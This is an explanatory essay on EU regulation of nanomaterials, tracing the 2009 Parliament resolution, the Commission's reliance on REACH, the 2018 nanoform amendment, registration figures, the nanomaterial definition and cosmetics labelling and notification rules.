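# The European Parliament's 2009 resolution on nanomaterials and the debate over whether existing law suffices

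## What the Commission concluded in 2008 and how Parliament answered

In June 2008 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that existing law covered "in principle" the risks of nanomaterials, which are materials made of very small particles. On 24 April 2009 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that rejected this conclusion and asked for rules that name nanomaterials. Most new technologies raise the same question of whether to rely on general law or write rules for the technology itself.

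### Small particles and a general chemicals law

Most EU law today defines a nanomaterial as having particles between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension, but there was no agreed definition in 2009. Carbon black and amorphous silica had been on sale for decades and made up by far the largest volumes, according to a summary of a 2012 Commission review republished on Parltrack. Nanosilver, carbon nanotubes and the very fine versions of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide sold in much smaller quantities but drew most of the attention.

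Particle size can affect hazard because reactions take place at surfaces, and smaller particles have more surface area per gram. A sphere's surface area per unit of volume equals 6 divided by its diameter, so a gram of particles 10 nanometres across has a thousand times the surface area of a gram of the same material in 10-micrometre particles. A substance can therefore be far more reactive in its nanoform (very small particles) than in its ordinary bulk form, although both have the same chemical identity. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones do not.

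Carl Schlyter, a Swedish Green MEP, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text for Parliament. Schlyter (2009), in *Poročilo o regulativnih vidikih nanomaterialov*, the Slovenian version of the environment committee's report, pointed to carbon nanotubes that caused the same kinds of damage as asbestos, carbon clusters that injured the brains of fish at low concentrations, and particles that cross the blood–brain barrier. These examples were a politician's selection. The EU's scientific committee on emerging health risks, whose opinions the report also cites, had found more narrowly that some nanomaterials were hazardous and that good data on exposure were generally scarce. Schlyter also noted that chemically identical nanomaterials from different producers can have different properties, which makes it harder to settle the matter with a few tests.

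The dispute centred on REACH, the EU's general chemicals regulation of 2006. REACH requires companies to register the substances they make or import and show how people can use them safely. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) receives and checks the registrations. Most duties apply only once a company makes or imports a set quantity of a substance per year, called the tonnage threshold. Lawyers call REACH horizontal legislation because it applies across many products, unlike sectoral legislation, which covers one product group, such as cosmetics or food.

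Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. Parliament amends and adopts them together with the Council, which represents the national governments. When MEPs want to raise a subject on which no proposal exists, they can adopt an own-initiative resolution, which states Parliament's position but is not legally binding.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission's *Regulatory Aspects of Nanomaterials*, a communication of 17 June 2008, argues that REACH applies to nanomaterials because they are "substances" under the regulation, even though no provision mentions them. A company that already sells a substance in bulk form and brings out a nanoform must update its registration with the nanoform's properties, any different hazard classification, and extra safety measures. ECHA can ask for more information than the legal minimum. The EU can also restrict a dangerous substance or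 require authorisation for its use, whatever the quantity.

The Commission then reviewed other areas of law in the same way. Worker protection law obliges every employer to assess risks and act on them, regardless of the technology or the amount of material. Nearly all product law requires a risk assessment. An authority must also assess and authorise medicines, novel foods and pesticides before they are sold, which lets officials check how the maker has dealt with nanomaterials. Cosmetics and ordinary consumer goods need no such approval, and authorities check them once they are on sale. In environmental law, permits for some 52,000 industrial installations could include conditions on nanomaterials, and the EU could add a nanomaterial to its list of priority water pollutants.

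The Commission thought the weakness lay in implementation, meaning the test methods, guidance and risk assessments that companies need to carry out their legal duties. It accepted that science could not yet fully explain the properties and risks of nanomaterials. It named nanomaterials as a current case in which concern was high enough to justify precautionary measures, but added that these need not be laws and could include research projects or recommendations. Until test guidelines for nanomaterials existed, companies would use the ordinary ones. The Commission said that laws, including their thresholds, "may have to be modified" as information arrived, and it promised to report on progress after three years.

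The Commission therefore held only provisionally to the existing-law view, the position that laws already in force cover a new technology's risks and that the main task is to apply them better. It had already made an exception in February 2008 by proposing that cosmetics makers declare any nanomaterials when they notify a product. It was also considering systematic pre-market checks for some medical devices.

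There is a reasonable case for this order of work. Legislators who cannot yet define or measure a material will struggle to write good rules for it, whereas general duties bind companies from the first day. But several powers under existing law were conditional, and most of these were of little use until somebody had identified the hazard. The EU could list a nanomaterial as a water pollutant depending on its hazardous properties, authorities could treat a waste as hazardous if the nanomaterial in it displayed the relevant properties, and restrictions were available where a risk existed.

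### Parliament's reply

MEPs focused on this weakness. The central claim in *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, the European Parliament's official summary of the resolution, is that current legislation is "effectively unable to address" the risks of nanomaterials because data and methods are lacking. On this view, the Commission had considered whether the law covered nanomaterials when it should have asked whether the law provided any protection.

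The amendments that Schlyter tabled in committee, collected in Parltrack's *Activities of Carl SCHLYTER related to 2008/2208(INI)*, show the steps most clearly. Landfill rules sort waste by how hazardous it is, but there is no agreed way to identify the hazards of a nanomaterial, so it goes wherever the rest of the discarded product goes. Air and water law sets limits by mass, but for nanomaterials the number of particles or their total surface area may matter more. Employers must assess risks at work, but they have no agreed method for doing so with nanomaterials and often no instrument that reliably detects them. The law applies in all of these cases, but companies can comply with it without anyone finding out whether the material is dangerous.

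MEPs also complained, in recital H of the resolution, that there was "no clear information about the actual use of nanomaterials in consumer products", a phrase that the European Commission's *Types and uses of nanomaterials, including safety aspects* (2012) later quoted. According to the committee's report, public lists counted more than 800 consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanomaterials. The makers' trade associations called the claims exaggerated but offered no figures. The report also describes Schlyter's attempt to survey the Swedish market, which produced a concrete answer in only two of seventeen cases, even after reminders.

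A new law cannot supply a missing test method. If the gap is in the science, rules that name nanomaterials would face it just as general ones do. The committee partly conceded this, since it listed missing methods alongside missing provisions as reasons why better implementation would not be enough. But legislators can decide what happens in the meantime, including who has to produce the data, whether sales wait for it, and whether workers may handle a material outside closed systems before anyone can measure their exposure. The two institutions seem to have disagreed mainly about these interim rules. The Commission's approach left most products on sale while the science developed, whereas the committee wanted the consequences of missing knowledge to fall on producers.

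Lawmakers had three options:

- existing law as it stands, with better guidance and enforcement;
- existing laws with specific provisions added;
- a separate law for nanomaterials.

The Commission chose to rely on existing law as it stood but allowed that additions might follow. Parliament asked for those additions rather than a separate law, because the committee thought the uses of nanotechnology in electronics, textiles, medicine, cleaning products, food and energy were too varied for a single framework. In March 2009, Parliament had approved new cosmetics rules with safety requirements for nanomaterials, as Agence Europe's *Way open for adoption for regulation on cosmetic products* (2009) reported. These rules were a working example of what MEPs wanted, and the committee cited them as proof that EU law needed amending.

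Some outside observers took positions between those of the Commission and Parliament. In *REACHing for nano*, written for the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, Denison (2009) argued that REACH, which did not mention nanomaterials, went a long way towards meeting the need to regulate them but still required more than minor changes.

The main demands in the resolution were these:

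- a Commission review of all relevant legislation within two years;
- a science-based definition of nanomaterials in EU law, and work towards an international one;
- explicit treatment of nanomaterials in the laws on chemicals, food, worker protection, air, water and waste, at the least;
- an evaluation of whether REACH needed changing;
- labels that put the word "nano" in brackets after the name of any ingredient in nanoform;
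- a public inventory of the types and uses of nanomaterials on the European market by June 2011, with a report on their safety.

Bergeson (2009), in *European Parliament Urges the Labeling of Nanomaterials in Consumer Products*, reported two of the changes to REACH that MEPs wanted the Commission to consider. One was a simplified registration for nanomaterials below one tonne a year. The other was to treat all nanomaterials as new substances, which would stop companies from relying on what they already knew about the bulk form. MEPs also asked for more research money, a permanent monitoring network and a public debate.

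### "No data, no market"

That list does not include the best-known demand of the episode, "no data, no market", the principle that nobody may sell a product until its maker has supplied safety data. Schlyter took it from REACH, which requires registration before sale. The principle is weaker than pre-market approval, because a company that supplies the required data can start selling without waiting for an authority's decision. One MEP, Jens Holm, tried to add an approval requirement. His version, in Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Jens HOLM related to 2008/2208(INI)*, would "fully implement" the principle through test-based assessment and approval of materials close to market use. The committee's final text includes the principle but not the approval step.

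Parliament was not united behind Schlyter at first. Its employment committee, in an opinion adopted by 41 votes to 1 in December 2008, welcomed the Commission's communication as a generally balanced overview and emphasised full compliance with existing worker protection law. The environment committee adopted Schlyter's report on 31 March 2009 by 21 votes to 14. According to the English summary in the European Parliament's *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials* file, the committee wanted the two-year review "to implement the principle 'no data, no market'" for all uses with potential health, environmental or safety impacts. ETUI-REHS's *'No data, no market' for nanotechnologies, MEPs say* (2009) also reported a call to withdraw products already on sale pending a safety assessment. The committee's text contains no such call, although a strict reading of the principle would support one.

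The full Parliament then voted on an alternative to the committee's motion. Five political groups, from the centre-right EPP-ED to the left-wing GUE/NGL and including Schlyter's own Greens, had tabled it. Several of its demands were softer than the committee's.

| Point | Committee report, 31 March 2009 | Text adopted 24 April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the two-year review | Implement "no data, no market" | "Ensure safety" |
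| REACH | Amend it, with new duties to apply within 18 months of entry into force | Evaluate the need to review it |
| Closed systems at work | Amend the law to require them until exposure is reliably detectable and controllable | Evaluate the need to review the law on this point |
| "Nano" on labels | Yes | Yes |
| Public inventory by June 2011 | Yes | Yes |

Parliament's summary of the adopted text and the Commission's formal reply, which answers the resolution by paragraph number, both confirm the change in the first row. Both use "to ensure safety", and neither contains "no data, no market". Because both condense the resolution (P6_TA(2009)0328), the phrase may still appear in a recital, but the principle was no longer in the request for a review, where the committee had put it.

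Accounts of the vote did not make clear that the texts had been switched. The British Green MEP Caroline Lucas, in a statement headed *Euro-Parliament Backs Green Calls For Action On 'Unchecked' Nanomaterials* (2009), welcomed the "overwhelming majority" that backed a Green colleague's report. Agence Europe's *MEPs call for more prudence* (2009) and Nanowerk (2009), a nanotechnology news site, also described the vote as the adoption of the own-initiative report. Months later, Nanowerk quoted the committee's sentence, including "no data, no market", as Parliament's request. Journalists probably worked from the committee's report, which had been public for weeks and carried the same rapporteur's name.

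The change mattered because "no data, no market" would have kept products off the market when data were missing, while "ensure safety" only stated a goal that the Commission had never disputed. The larger groups may well have supported the resolution because of the softer wording, given that the committee had split 21 to 14 and the plenary was close to unanimous, but that is an inference from the texts and the votes.

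Sources give two different counts for the plenary vote, both showing almost no opposition. Parliament's file gives 362 votes to 4, with 5 abstentions. EUobserver's *Parliament wants tighter nano regulation* and Nanowerk both give 391 to 3, with 4 abstentions. The vote entry in the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2009) has no figures and refers readers to an annex. The first count adds up to 371 members and the second to 398, a gap that looks too large for a copying error. Most likely, Parliament held two ballots on the same item and the sources reported different ones.

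### Reactions and the Commission's answer

The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, had called the committee's report a significant victory. Environmental and consumer groups also welcomed the plenary vote, while industry groups, according to Nanowerk, warned that "improper" regulation could stifle one of Europe's growth industries. Lucas wrote of a "complete overhaul" of EU legislation within two years, but MEPs had requested a review in that time.

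The Commission replied on 14 July 2009 with its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*. It agreed to review the relevant legislation and report in 2011, and to propose regulatory change "where necessary". It also agreed that the EU needed a definition, preferably a global one. It was noncommittal on the remaining demands. Parliament had asked for a public inventory, and the Commission offered to "present information on types and uses". Parliament wanted labels to show every ingredient in nanoform. The Commission said it would look into this, but its view was that labels should warn of risks and hazards. It expected public spending on safety research to rise from nearly €50 million over 2004–2008 to at least €100 million by 2013, and it declined to change its criteria for choosing research projects. It did not withdraw the claim that existing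 law covered the risks in principle.

Stavros Dimas (2009), the environment commissioner, spoke on 9 October at a Brussels conference on nanomaterials already on the market. Nanowerk treated his statement that autumn as the first response to MEPs, because the Commission had adopted its July reply but not yet formally sent it. The Commission was still promising what it had promised in that reply, a review, with new rules only if the review showed a need for them. According to Nanowerk, the Commission's departments disagreed about how much would be needed. The environment and health departments favoured stronger legislation, while the enterprise and industry department preferred rules that were less strict or less specific to nanomaterials.

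## How a general chemicals law can apply to nanomaterials and still miss their risks

Companies had to send ECHA their first large batch of REACH registrations by the end of November 2010, nineteen months after Parliament's resolution. These registrations tested both institutions' claims, and officials found very little in them about nanomaterials. Information about a nanoform could be lost at every stage of the process, often without any clear breach of the law.

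### A nanomaterial's path through REACH before 2020

REACH defines a substance as a chemical element and its compounds, whatever the particle size. A nanoform therefore usually shared a registration with the bulk form, and ECHA could not tell from the substance's name or formula whether a nanoform existed.

The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012) left open whether some nanoforms might count as separate substances. This distinction affected when companies had to register them. Companies could register substances already on the market in stages, with a last deadline in 2018 for smaller volumes, but they had to register a new substance before selling it. The Commission thought it unreasonable to demand immediate registration while a company could still interpret the rules to mean that its nanomaterial was a form of an existing substance.

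The next step is the tonnage threshold, which requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne a year. At 10 tonnes it must also assess the risks of the substance's uses in a chemical safety report, and further test requirements begin at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. These thresholds are based on mass alone, like the air and water limits that Schlyter had criticised. Yet 0.4 tonnes of 10-nanometre particles have as much surface as 400 tonnes of the same material in 10-micrometre particles. The first quantity is below the lowest REACH threshold, while the second is in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band. More surface does not necessarily mean more harm, so the comparison does not prove the thresholds wrong, but they do not account for surface area, which is one of the main reasons for looking at nanomaterials separately.

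For a company above the threshold, the combined quantity of all forms of the substance determines which test data it must supply. The registrant had to ensure that every form in the dossier was safe, but the European Commission acknowledged that there was "no prescription to undertake specific tests for each different form". Registrants also did not have to explain how they had dealt with the different forms, although ECHA encouraged them to. A company could test the bulk powder, conclude that the substance was safe and sell the nanoform under the same registration. A later Commission paper accepted that tests on larger particles will sometimes miss the hazards of a nanoform.

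Even tests on the nanoform itself could miss its risks. When the Commission eventually amended REACH, its draft described several unsuitable methods (Council of the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX amending Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2018). The Ames test, for instance, checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, but some nanoforms cannot get through the bacterial cell wall, so a negative result may mean only that the particles never got in. Toxicologists often estimate whether a chemical will accumulate in living things from how it divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol, but this measure often fails for nanoforms. At the lowest tonnage, companies tested short-term toxicity by mouth, although the Commission considered inhalation the more relevant route for nanoforms.

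ECHA's power to ask for more data was the last safeguard. In its 2017 strategy on nanoforms, ECHA wrote that using its evaluation powers on nanomaterials had become "increasingly challenging and resource intensive". It blamed recent rulings by its Board of Appeal, which hears companies' challenges to ECHA decisions. ECHA also said the lack of hazard data made it hard to identify specific concerns, and without a specific concern, asking for more data is harder to justify.

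### What the Commission found in 2012

By February 2012, companies had selected "nanomaterial" as the form of the substance in 7 registrations and 18 hazard notifications. A companion regulation on classification and labelling requires these notifications, which tell ECHA about hazardous substances that companies sell in any quantity. The counts were too low because filling in the field was voluntary. A further assessment identified more substances with nanoforms.

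The content of the dossiers is stronger evidence than the count. The European Commission found that many registrations for substances known to have nanoforms did not make clear which forms they covered or how the data related to the nanoform. Few gave much information on using the nanomaterial safely. The Commission attributed this partly to missing guidance and partly to the general wording of the REACH annexes that set out the data requirements. These findings support the MEPs' complaint about missing data, though they do not show that the products were dangerous.

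The Commission nevertheless concluded that REACH was the best possible framework. Its main evidence was a 2009 opinion from the EU's scientific committee on emerging health risks. The committee recognized that some nanomaterials were hazardous, but noted that others, such as carbon black and titanium dioxide, had shown low toxicity over long use. Published data did not support the general hypothesis that smaller particles are more reactive and therefore more toxic. The committee recommended assessing nanomaterials case by case, as with other chemicals, some of which are toxic and some not. The surface-area argument is therefore a reason to test a nanoform but not a basis for predicting the result.

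The European Food Safety Authority reached a similar view in 2011, and the European Medicines Agency took a similar approach. By the time of the review, regulators had authorised 20 medicines and three food contact materials involving nanomaterials, so useful risk assessments were possible.

This is good evidence against treating all nanomaterials as hazardous, but weaker evidence that REACH was working. In food and medicine, case-by-case assessment comes with pre-market approval. Under REACH, the company does the assessment, and before 2020 it could do it without distinguishing the nanoform from the bulk form. Schlyter had also stressed how much nanomaterials differ, but concluded that producers should have to supply the missing data.

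In a talk given for Germany's Federal Office for Chemicals, *Nanoskalige chemische Substanzen und REACH aus Sicht der BOB*, Schröder (2012) judged REACH suitable in principle for regulating nanomaterials. But the regulation had no clear data requirements for them, and nothing in it triggered a check of their specific properties.

The Commission declined to change the thresholds for small volumes. It argued that companies made most of the nanomaterials under scientific debate in quantities of at least one tonne a year. It said the rest mostly went into technical uses, such as catalysts, or were enclosed in equipment or bound into another material, so consumers and the environment were unlikely to be much exposed. This may well be right, but REACH could not provide the data to confirm it, because companies do not register substances they make in quantities below one tonne a year.

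### The 2018 amendment

The Commission took six more years to change the annexes. The European Commission's *Verordnung (EU) 2018/1881 der Kommission* (2018), the German text of the amending regulation, repeats that REACH is the best possible framework but adds that more specific rules within it had proved necessary. The draft that went to the Council of the European Union stated more bluntly that, without minimum information on nanoforms, it was "not possible to ascertain whether the potential risks have been adequately assessed". Parliament had made a similar argument in 2009, although the Commission presented the new rules as clarifying existing duties.

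Since 1 January 2020, a registration that covers nanoforms has had to meet several additional requirements:

- The company must describe each nanoform, including its particle size, shape and surface properties. It can group similar nanoforms into a "set" if it shows that the differences between them do not affect the assessment of hazard, exposure or risk.
- It must say which nanoforms its safety report covers and provide information on their uses and on exposure to them.
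- It must report how fast a nanoform dissolves and how readily it forms dust. Short-term toxicity tests use inhalation unless people are unlikely to be exposed, and tests on mammalian cells replace the Ames test where that test does not work.
- It can use data from one form to show that another is safe only with a scientific justification, as the European Commission's draft annex sets out. Similar molecular structure is not enough.

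The amendment also changed the rules for older substances made in small quantities. Companies had to produce new toxicity data for these substances only if there were signs of a problem, which they could often look for with computer models based on chemical structure. Because the models could not yet identify risky nanoforms, the Commission told companies to treat insolubility as a warning sign instead.

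Two hypothetical firms show what changed and what stayed the same. Firm A makes 50 tonnes of a substance a year, 49.6 tonnes in bulk form and 0.4 tonnes as a nanoform. Firm B makes 0.4 tonnes a year of a different nanomaterial and nothing else. Any phase-in deadline has passed for both firms.

| Duty under REACH | Firm A: 50 tonnes, 0.4 of them a nanoform | Firm B: 0.4 tonnes, all a nanomaterial |
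|---|---|---|
| Registration before 2020 | Required, with all forms counted together | Not required |
| Test data before 2020 | Data for the 10–100 tonne band, with no separate tests prescribed for the nanoform | None |
| Safety report before 2020 | Required, but with no clear duty to set out how it covered the nanoform | None |
| Registration since 2020 | Required, with the nanoform identified and described | Not required |
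| Test data since 2020 | Data for the 10–100 tonne band that address the nanoform, from tests or a justified use of other data | None |
| Safety report since 2020 | Required, with the nanoform covered explicitly | None |

Since total tonnage determines the data requirements, Firm A's 0.4 tonnes of nanoform now have to meet the standard for a 50-tonne substance. Firm B's 0.4 tonnes are still outside the registration system. Firm B would have to notify ECHA if its material met the criteria for a hazardous substance, but REACH does not require it to run the tests that might reveal this. Before 2020 the authorities might have known equally little about both nanomaterials. The amendment greatly improved the position for Firm A's material but did not change it for Firm B's. Parliament's idea of a simplified registration below one tonne would have covered materials like Firm B's.

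The choice of legal instrument limited what the amendment could do. The Commission can change the REACH annexes with the help of a committee of national representatives, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. The one-tonne threshold is in the main articles, which can be changed only through a full legislative procedure. Amending the annexes made it easier to add specific provisions to the general law, but it left the basic structure of REACH unchanged.

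### Registrations since 2020

Few companies were ready. *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2020) reports that ECHA had received 95 submissions covering 36 substances by late February 2020, although it expected updates for about 300. Half of the incoming dossiers failed the completeness check, which tests whether a dossier has all the required parts. The Nanotechnology Industries Association cited reasons including a missing lead registrant, poorly justified sets of nanoforms and basic administrative errors. ECHA warned that nanomaterials covered by REACH but lacking a valid registration were on the market illegally.

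Papers for ECHA's expert group on nanomaterials show that numbers then rose (ECHA, 2021; ECHA, *Tour de table*, 2022; and, for the following meeting, ECHA, 2022). The most recent count is an ECHA figure in slides by VdMi (2024), an association of German pigment and filler manufacturers.

| Date | Substances with registered nanoforms | Dossiers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 36 | 95 (submissions, many incomplete) | Bergeson and Hutton |
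| March 2021 | 81 | 247 | ECHA |
| April 2022 | 149 | 600 | ECHA |
| September 2022 | 158 | 713 | ECHA |
| November 2024 | 176 | 939 | VdMi |

Some of the large increase from the handful of labelled registrations in 2012 would have happened anyway, because the registration deadlines of 2013 and 2018 brought in many more substances. But the amendment made a voluntary field legally mandatory, and it is hard to see what else could have produced nano-specific data on this scale.

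It is less clear how many registrations are still missing. Only 18 substances were added between September 2022 and late 2024, so the total seems to be levelling off at about three-fifths of the 300 that ECHA expected. Either many companies are breaking the law or the estimate was too high. ECHA based it on the Belgian and French national inventories and an EU catalogue of cosmetics ingredients, which can include materials that companies do not have to register under REACH. The Nanotechnology Industries Association (2020) reported that ECHA's estimate was 375 in June 2020 before returning to 300, and that the European pigment association Eurocolour thought 30% of the entries it had checked in an EU list were wrong. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate because there is no reliable count of the nanomaterials that ought to be registered.

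A complete dossier can also contain poor data. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) called the new requirements a good first step but said many dossiers still lacked required data, often on the identity and properties of the nanoform. It drew on a review by German authorities, which the country's occupational safety institute, BAuA, published as *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025). A summary in the OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a collection of updates from governments and other bodies, adds that ECHA had reviewed only a few of these dossiers and that companies often failed to revise them.

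Part of the problem is a lack of suitable test methods. When a safety report is required, the amendment calls for an assessment of how the nanoform moves through the body. But in 2022 Dutch officials told ECHA's expert group that the standard international test for this did not apply to nanomaterials and that a replacement was still being developed. ECHA had already given companies a template for explaining why they could not meet a requirement that had no validated test.

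Industry rejects much of the German criticism. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025) maintain that their members' dossiers are complete and prove the substances safe. They argue that many pigments have always consisted of particles this small and became "nanomaterials" only when the EU adopted a definition, so older studies labelled as bulk data may have used the nanoform. This is a fair point about long-established pigments, which matter a great deal here because members of the two associations led the registration of 113 of the 176 substances. It does not apply to newly developed nanoforms, and even for an old pigment someone has to show that the tested sample matched what is on sale now. The associations accept that studies need case-by-case assessment, and both sides agree that the rules for sets of similar nanoforms are too complicated.

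ECHA's checks are the best way to settle the dispute, but they are slow. The agency planned checks on titanium dioxide and multi-walled carbon nanotubes for 2021, starting with how companies had described their nanoforms and later covering hazard data. ECHA's *Decision on a compliance check* (2023) required more information on one set of titanium dioxide nanoforms, which counts against the claim that there are no gaps. Checks on titanium dioxide were still under way in mid-2025.

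Results for individual materials have so far supported the scientific committee's 2009 view that nanomaterials differ from one another. German authorities began evaluating the nanoforms of zinc oxide in 2017. Bergeson and Hutton (2024) report in *UBA Concludes REACH Evaluation of Environmental Aspects of Nano Zinc Oxide* that the German Environment Agency found the tested nanoforms about as toxic to aquatic life as other zinc compounds. By contrast, according to the OECD collection, in October 2024 the EU classified multi-walled carbon tubes within a certain range of lengths and diameters, including some nanotubes, as presumed human carcinogens that also damage organs after repeated exposure. A blanket rule would have treated the two materials alike. But Schlyter had warned of asbestos-like harm from carbon nanotubes in 2009, and an EU-wide classification under the general system took another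 fifteen years.

### The planned revision of REACH

In mid-2025 the Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH in December 2025. According to the OECD, the revision was to update the definition of a nanoform and possibly change the rules on sets and on downstream users, the companies that buy a chemical and use it in their own work.

The German authorities see a gap in how the law covers downstream users. BAuA's *Obligations of a downstream user in the context of nanoforms* explains that a downstream user who turns a bulk substance into a nanoform has no duty to register the result, but may have to assess the risks, extend its safety data sheet or write its own safety report. BAuA proposed that any downstream user producing at least one tonne of nanoforms a year should notify ECHA with a description, the quantities, instructions for safe use and a safety report.

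VdMi objected that companies would have to check millions of products for new nanoforms, including paints and mixtures made with already-registered pigments. It said suppliers already receive the relevant information from their customers under existing rules. Eurocolour and VdMi also doubt that the problem exists on any significant scale, because breaking a bulk material into such small particles takes far more energy than ordinary manufacturing uses. If that is true, a more narrowly worded duty should affect very few companies. The associations' objection to the cost is strongest against the proposal's broad wording, which could also cover routine processing of registered nanoforms.

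A revision for nanomaterials alone would leave some causes of poor compliance in place. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) describes ECHA's latest report on how the chemicals laws are working. In that report, the agency names data quality and late registration updates as problems for chemicals in general.

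## What became of the definition, the labels and the inventory

The definition Parliament had requested came after two and a half years, whereas amending the REACH annexes took nine. The definition came first because rules that mention nanomaterials need a way to determine which materials they cover.

### Counting particles

Other countries could use a looser definition. As the European Commission explained in 2012, most of them used a definition to pick out individual materials and then decided what data to request. EU rules on labelling or authorisation apply directly to every producer, so each producer needs to know definitely whether its material counts as a nanomaterial.

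The Commission's recommendation of 18 October 2011 defines a nanomaterial as one in which at least 50% of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The definition covers natural, accidental and manufactured particles, and counts particles stuck together in clumps individually. It is not binding until a law adopts its wording. The Commission admitted that the size limits had no clear scientific justification, but chose them because many of the known effects arise in that range and most other definitions already used it.

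Counting particles gives a very different result from weighing them. If a powder contains equal numbers of 10-nanometre and 1,000-nanometre spheres of the same material, each large sphere is 100 times as wide as a small one and so has a million times the volume and mass (100 × 100 × 100). The small spheres make up half of the particles but only about a millionth of the mass. This powder just meets the EU definition, but a test based on weight would find almost no nanomaterial in it. The EU's scientific committee on emerging health risks preferred counting because a few large particles can outweigh a great many small ones.

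Counting particles also has drawbacks. The small spheres in that powder account for only about a ten-thousandth of its total surface area, so a high count does not guarantee much of the extra surface area that raised concern. Most instruments do not count particles directly, and some companies complained that ordinary powders qualified because they contained many tiny particles that made up hardly any of their mass. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) answers that the definition only identifies materials that may need closer examination and does not predict which ones are dangerous.

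The scientific committee had proposed a much lower threshold. Its opinion of December 2010 sorted materials into three categories by average particle size, as CosmeticsDesign's *European scientific body advises on nanomaterial definition* (2010) reported. A material with an average between 100 and 500 nanometres would count as a nanomaterial if the spread of sizes suggested that at least 0.15% of its particles were likely to be smaller than 100 nanometres. The figure of 0.15% came from a statistical convention and does not mark a level at which harm begins. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average, which leaves roughly 0.15% at each end. A powder with an average of 250 nanometres and a standard deviation of 50 is therefore right on the committee's line, because 250 − 3 × 50 = 100, but far below the 50% rule's threshold.

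The Nanotechnology Industries Association objected to the 0.15% threshold, and the Commission also rejected it. Most solid materials contain a few nanoparticles, so the threshold could have covered too many of them and made it hard to tailor the rules. But the Commission's 50% threshold has no firmer scientific basis, and the Commission later called it a convention that names a material after its main component. A US reporting rule leaves out materials with less than 1% of nanoparticles by weight, and Australia used a threshold of 10% by number. European trade unions proposed 80%, with anything between 10% and 80% treated as a mixture of nanoform and bulk form. *EC definition of nanomaterial provides proper basis*, from the Dutch public health institute RIVM, accepted the Commission's definition as a starting point for regulation but listed scientific issues that still needed attention.

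The 2011 text allowed lawmakers to lower the threshold to as little as 1% where concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness justified it, but no EU law did so. In June 2022, at the end of a review due in 2014, the Commission removed this option over the objections of campaign groups. It argued that a variable threshold could mean the same material counted as a nanomaterial in one sector but not in another. The revision also limited the definition to solid particles. It excluded any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the figure for uniform spheres 1,000 nanometres across, which gave companies a quick way to rule materials out.

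The long review hindered consistency. The laws on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents) and medical devices adopted the 2011 definition, as did the REACH annexes. Food and cosmetics law already had their own definitions, and officials in both sectors decided to wait for the review to finish. In 2022, cosmetics law still covered only intentionally made materials that were insoluble or persistent. Food law covered "engineered nanomaterials" and set no percentage.

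### Labels, notification and approval

MEPs had more success with labels. EU laws on cosmetics, food and biocides now require the bracketed "nano" that MEPs had asked for. The European Commission had wanted labels to warn of hazards. By the time it published *Nanomaterials* (2012), a memo on its second regulatory review, it favoured labels that tell people what a product contains, but only for products that already carry an ingredients list. This leaves out clothing, sports equipment and electronics.

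A label does not show that an ingredient is safe. Checks before sale matter more for safety, and they vary greatly between sectors.

| Sector | Check before sale | Nano-specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Novel foods | EU authorisation | Engineered nanomaterials count as novel foods, and applicants must justify their test methods |
| Biocides | Approval of the active substance, then of the product | Approval of a substance excludes its nanoform unless explicitly stated |
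| Medical devices | Certification by an independent body for higher-risk devices | Stricter risk class where the nanomaterial is more likely to enter the body |
| Cosmetics | EU list of permitted colorants, preservatives and UV filters; no approval for most other ingredients | Advance notification of products containing other nanomaterials |
| Most other consumer goods | None | None |

When an authority must give approval first, missing data count against the applicant. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had too little data to reach a conclusion on silver hydrosol, a proposed food contact material. Silver hydrosol was not among the three such materials that the European Commission listed as authorised in 2012. In cosmetics, the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety found the UV filter ETH-50 safe on the skin at a concentration of 10%, but would not recommend sprays without more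 information. This is close to the "no data, no market" principle that Schlyter wanted. Medicines law has much the same effect without any provisions on nanomaterials, because the regulator examines every product.

Nano-specific wording matters more where no such examination takes place. For most cosmetic ingredients, officials learn about a nanomaterial through the notification, which companies send six months before sale. The Commission can then ask the scientific committee for an opinion. In March 2024, after several of these opinions had raised safety concerns, the Commission banned nanoforms of copper, gold and platinum, among others, from cosmetics.

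In July 2025 the Commission proposed ending advance notification of nanomaterials in cosmetics as part of a package to simplify chemicals law. According to a summary by the European Parliament, companies had to submit this notification in addition to the ordinary one for every cosmetic product. Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *The reset will change the EU Cosmetics Regulation* quotes the Commission's reasoning that products with nanomaterials "should not be considered less safe than other cosmetic products", since they undergo the same safety assessment. The Commission had made much the same argument in 2008 for relying on existing law. It may be right about the average product, but the company carries out that assessment itself, and advance notification gives officials a chance to check it before people start using the product.

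National governments and MEPs refused to drop the duty. Parliament's environment committee voted to restore it in April 2026, as the Council had already done in its negotiating position, according to National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026). The June compromise kept notification before sale, according to the Council's statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products*. Parliament gave its final approval on 22 October, Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reported. Ministers approved the package in November, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) said it was expected to be published before the end of the year. The package amends the laws on cosmetics, fertilisers and hazard labelling, and leaves the REACH requirements for nanoforms in place.

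### Titanium dioxide and the veto on the food definition

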